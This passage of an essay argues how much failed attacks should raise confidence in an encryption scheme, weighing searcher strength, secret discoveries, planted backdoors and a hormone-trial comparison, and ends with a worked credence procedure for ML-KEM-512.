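The credence that the scheme is sound can't rise above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, however often the experts repeat their review. A single failed search by the stronger searcher raises it to 0.92.

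The stronger searcher also matters before it reports any result. Its arrival does not change the mathematics, so the credence that the scheme is sound stays at 0.68. But the next search has a 25% chance of breaking the scheme if the stronger searcher does it, compared with 4% if the experts do. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the only question was whether the statement was true. Users of a cipher also need to know whether anyone is about to find a flaw, and a long record of failed attacks by weaker searchers provides little evidence about that.

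A record of failure can also discourage people from searching. Anthropic asked its model to improve the best attack on a weakened form of the cipher AES, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. The model ended early runs by saying there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. The researchers told it to keep looking for new ideas, and three days later it found the main idea behind an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Human experts may well react as the model did at first. If so, the later years of a cipher's unbroken record involve less real searching than the early ones and should count for less as evidence that it is secure.

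Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence must rest "not on the absence of attacks" but on the ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny. In the formula, f is zero for a scheme that nobody has examined, so the absence of attacks on it is no evidence that it is secure.

A strong searcher's failure can be valuable evidence. In November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards meant to resist quantum computers. It reported no improved attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no improved quantum attacks on systems built on unstructured lattices, which lack the extra algebraic patterns that make others more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, calls this,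 together with some supporting theory, "meaningful evidence" that the unstructured systems are secure. CIRG also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Estimating f requires this information.

### Weaknesses that people keep secret

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing its unreleased models, each company had discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods the internet relies on. The flaws are mathematical, not programming mistakes, and "have always existed". The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said that the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

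Three days earlier, the US agencies ONCD, NSA, and CISA had confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries affect cryptography in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British official who called the discovery new and valid. So some widely trusted schemes were weaker than their record suggested. The companies do not say whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, other groups with similar models can probably find them too.

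Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects outsiders' guesses, several of which point to elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the two main methods of web encryption. He also asks whether the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, already knew, which only people with access to classified information can answer. This matters because a failed search is evidence only if the searchers would have announced a success. A mathematician who found a solution of Fermat's equation would have had every reason to publish it, but an intelligence agency that finds an attack can keep it secret and use it.

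The f in the formula is therefore the chance that somebody would have found a flaw, multiplied by the chance that the public would have heard about it. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, f is 0.27, and a public record without attacks raises a credence of 0.5 to only 0.58, instead of the 0.91 it would reach if the public always heard. The AI companies' discoveries were secret at first, and during that time the public record looked just as it would have if nobody had found anything.

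Deliberate deception is even harder to rule out, because anyone who plants a weakness in a scheme will choose one that the usual reviews are likely to miss. If reviewers have a 5% chance of finding the weakness, their failure to find it multiplies the odds that the scheme is honest by only about 1.05. Soghoian recalls that the Snowden disclosures revealed NSA efforts to put backdoors into hardware and standards.

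### When checking is expensive

Even in cryptography, some attacks are much harder to check than others. Anyone with a good server can run the attack on HAWK-256 and see whether it recovers the key. The attack on weakened AES needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can run it. The model found this attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

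Checking a medical claim can take years. During the 1980s and 1990s, many studies followed women after menopause and found that those who took hormones had roughly a third to a half less heart disease than those who did not. Many doctors concluded that hormones protected the heart. An American trial, the Women's Health Initiative, then randomly assigned 16,608 women to take either estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of about five years, and reported that the rate of heart disease was about 29% higher in the hormone group than in the placebo group.

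The earlier studies had mostly compared women who chose hormones with women who did not, and those who chose them tended to be healthier and better off already. Another study of the same design would have had the same problem, so the number of studies made the case look stronger than it was. No single patient could have refuted the claim either, because a woman who had a heart attack while taking hormones might have had one anyway. The claim was also inexact. Later analyses suggest that the effect depends on a woman's age and on how soon after menopause she starts. A doctor who suspected all this in 1995 would have needed thousands of volunteers and years of waiting to settle the matter, whereas a doubter of HAWK in 2026 could settle it with a calculation.

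### Whether mathematics is a special case

A critic could argue that the hormone trial proves people can learn little about calibration from mathematics. Mathematical evidence has no measurement error, mathematical facts do not vary from patient to patient, and a proof settles a question permanently. Someone with excellent judgement about conjectures might be very bad at judging drugs, and a cardiologist could not have learned from number theory how healthy hormone users were before they started taking hormones.

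This is right about the numbers. We can't use a credence of 0.95 in Fermat's Last Theorem to judge how likely a drug is to work, or use the share of conjectures that turn out false to estimate the share of medical findings that do.

Some errors of reasoning are easier to see in mathematics because it has fewer other sources of error. When a medical consensus collapses, the cause may be chance, bad measurements, an unusual group of patients or poor reasoning, and people may argue about it for decades. HAWK's specification was public and exact, and its security proof was correct, so the mistake was in judging how much the failed attacks had shown. The doctors who trusted the hormone studies made a similar mistake when they treated many studies with a shared weakness as if they were independent. In both fields, it helps to ask how likely a search was to succeed and which assumptions the evidence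 shares. The history of Fermat's Last Theorem does not show whether practice on conjectures would make anyone better at judging medical studies.

### Setting a credence on an encryption standard

The same questions serve as a short procedure for setting a credence. The example is ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of a NIST standard based on structured lattices, and all the probabilities are illustrative.

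1. Write down a claim that a stranger could settle, with a date. For example: by the end of 2027, nobody will have published a way for ordinary computers to break ML-KEM-512 in fewer than 2^80 operations.
2. Start from how often similar claims have failed. Bernstein, in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, compares groups of NIST submissions by their "currently-known-failure rates", a careful phrase, since a scheme that nobody has broken may still be weak. SIKE, another candidate from NIST's post-quantum program, fell to a laptop in an hour. ML-KEM has had more scrutiny than most, so suppose it has a 10% chance of a flaw this serious. The odds are 9 to 1 that it has none.
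3. For each further search that failed, estimate the chance that it would have succeeded and that the public would have heard. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers. If f was 0.5, the odds double to 18 to 1. A proof that ML-KEM is as hard to break as a lattice problem adds nothing, because the doubt is about the lattice problem.
4. Count the evidence on the other side, including results that fall short of an attack. Anthropic also found a quantum method that exploits the structure in these lattices. It is wildly impractical: in Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*, the cryptographer Noah Stephens-Davidowitz says it would need a computer "much larger than the observable universe". But he adds that it uses ideas cryptographers had not been aware of. CIRG also mentions recent theoretical improvements in attacks on structured lattices by ordinary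 computers. If such results are twice as likely when a serious flaw exists, the odds fall back to 9 to 1.
5. Turn the credence about the flaw into one about the claim. If a flaw exists, suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody finds and publishes it by the end of 2027. The claim then fails with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it deserves a credence of 0.95.
6. Change the weakest figure and repeat the calculation. Starting from a 30% chance of a serious flaw gives 0.85, and starting from 3% gives 0.985.

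The 0.95 therefore depends mainly on the starting figure, as confidence in Fermat's Last Theorem did before Ribet's result. Users of ML-KEM can protect themselves without settling that figure. CIRG recommends combining two schemes that rest on different mathematics, so an attacker would have to break both.
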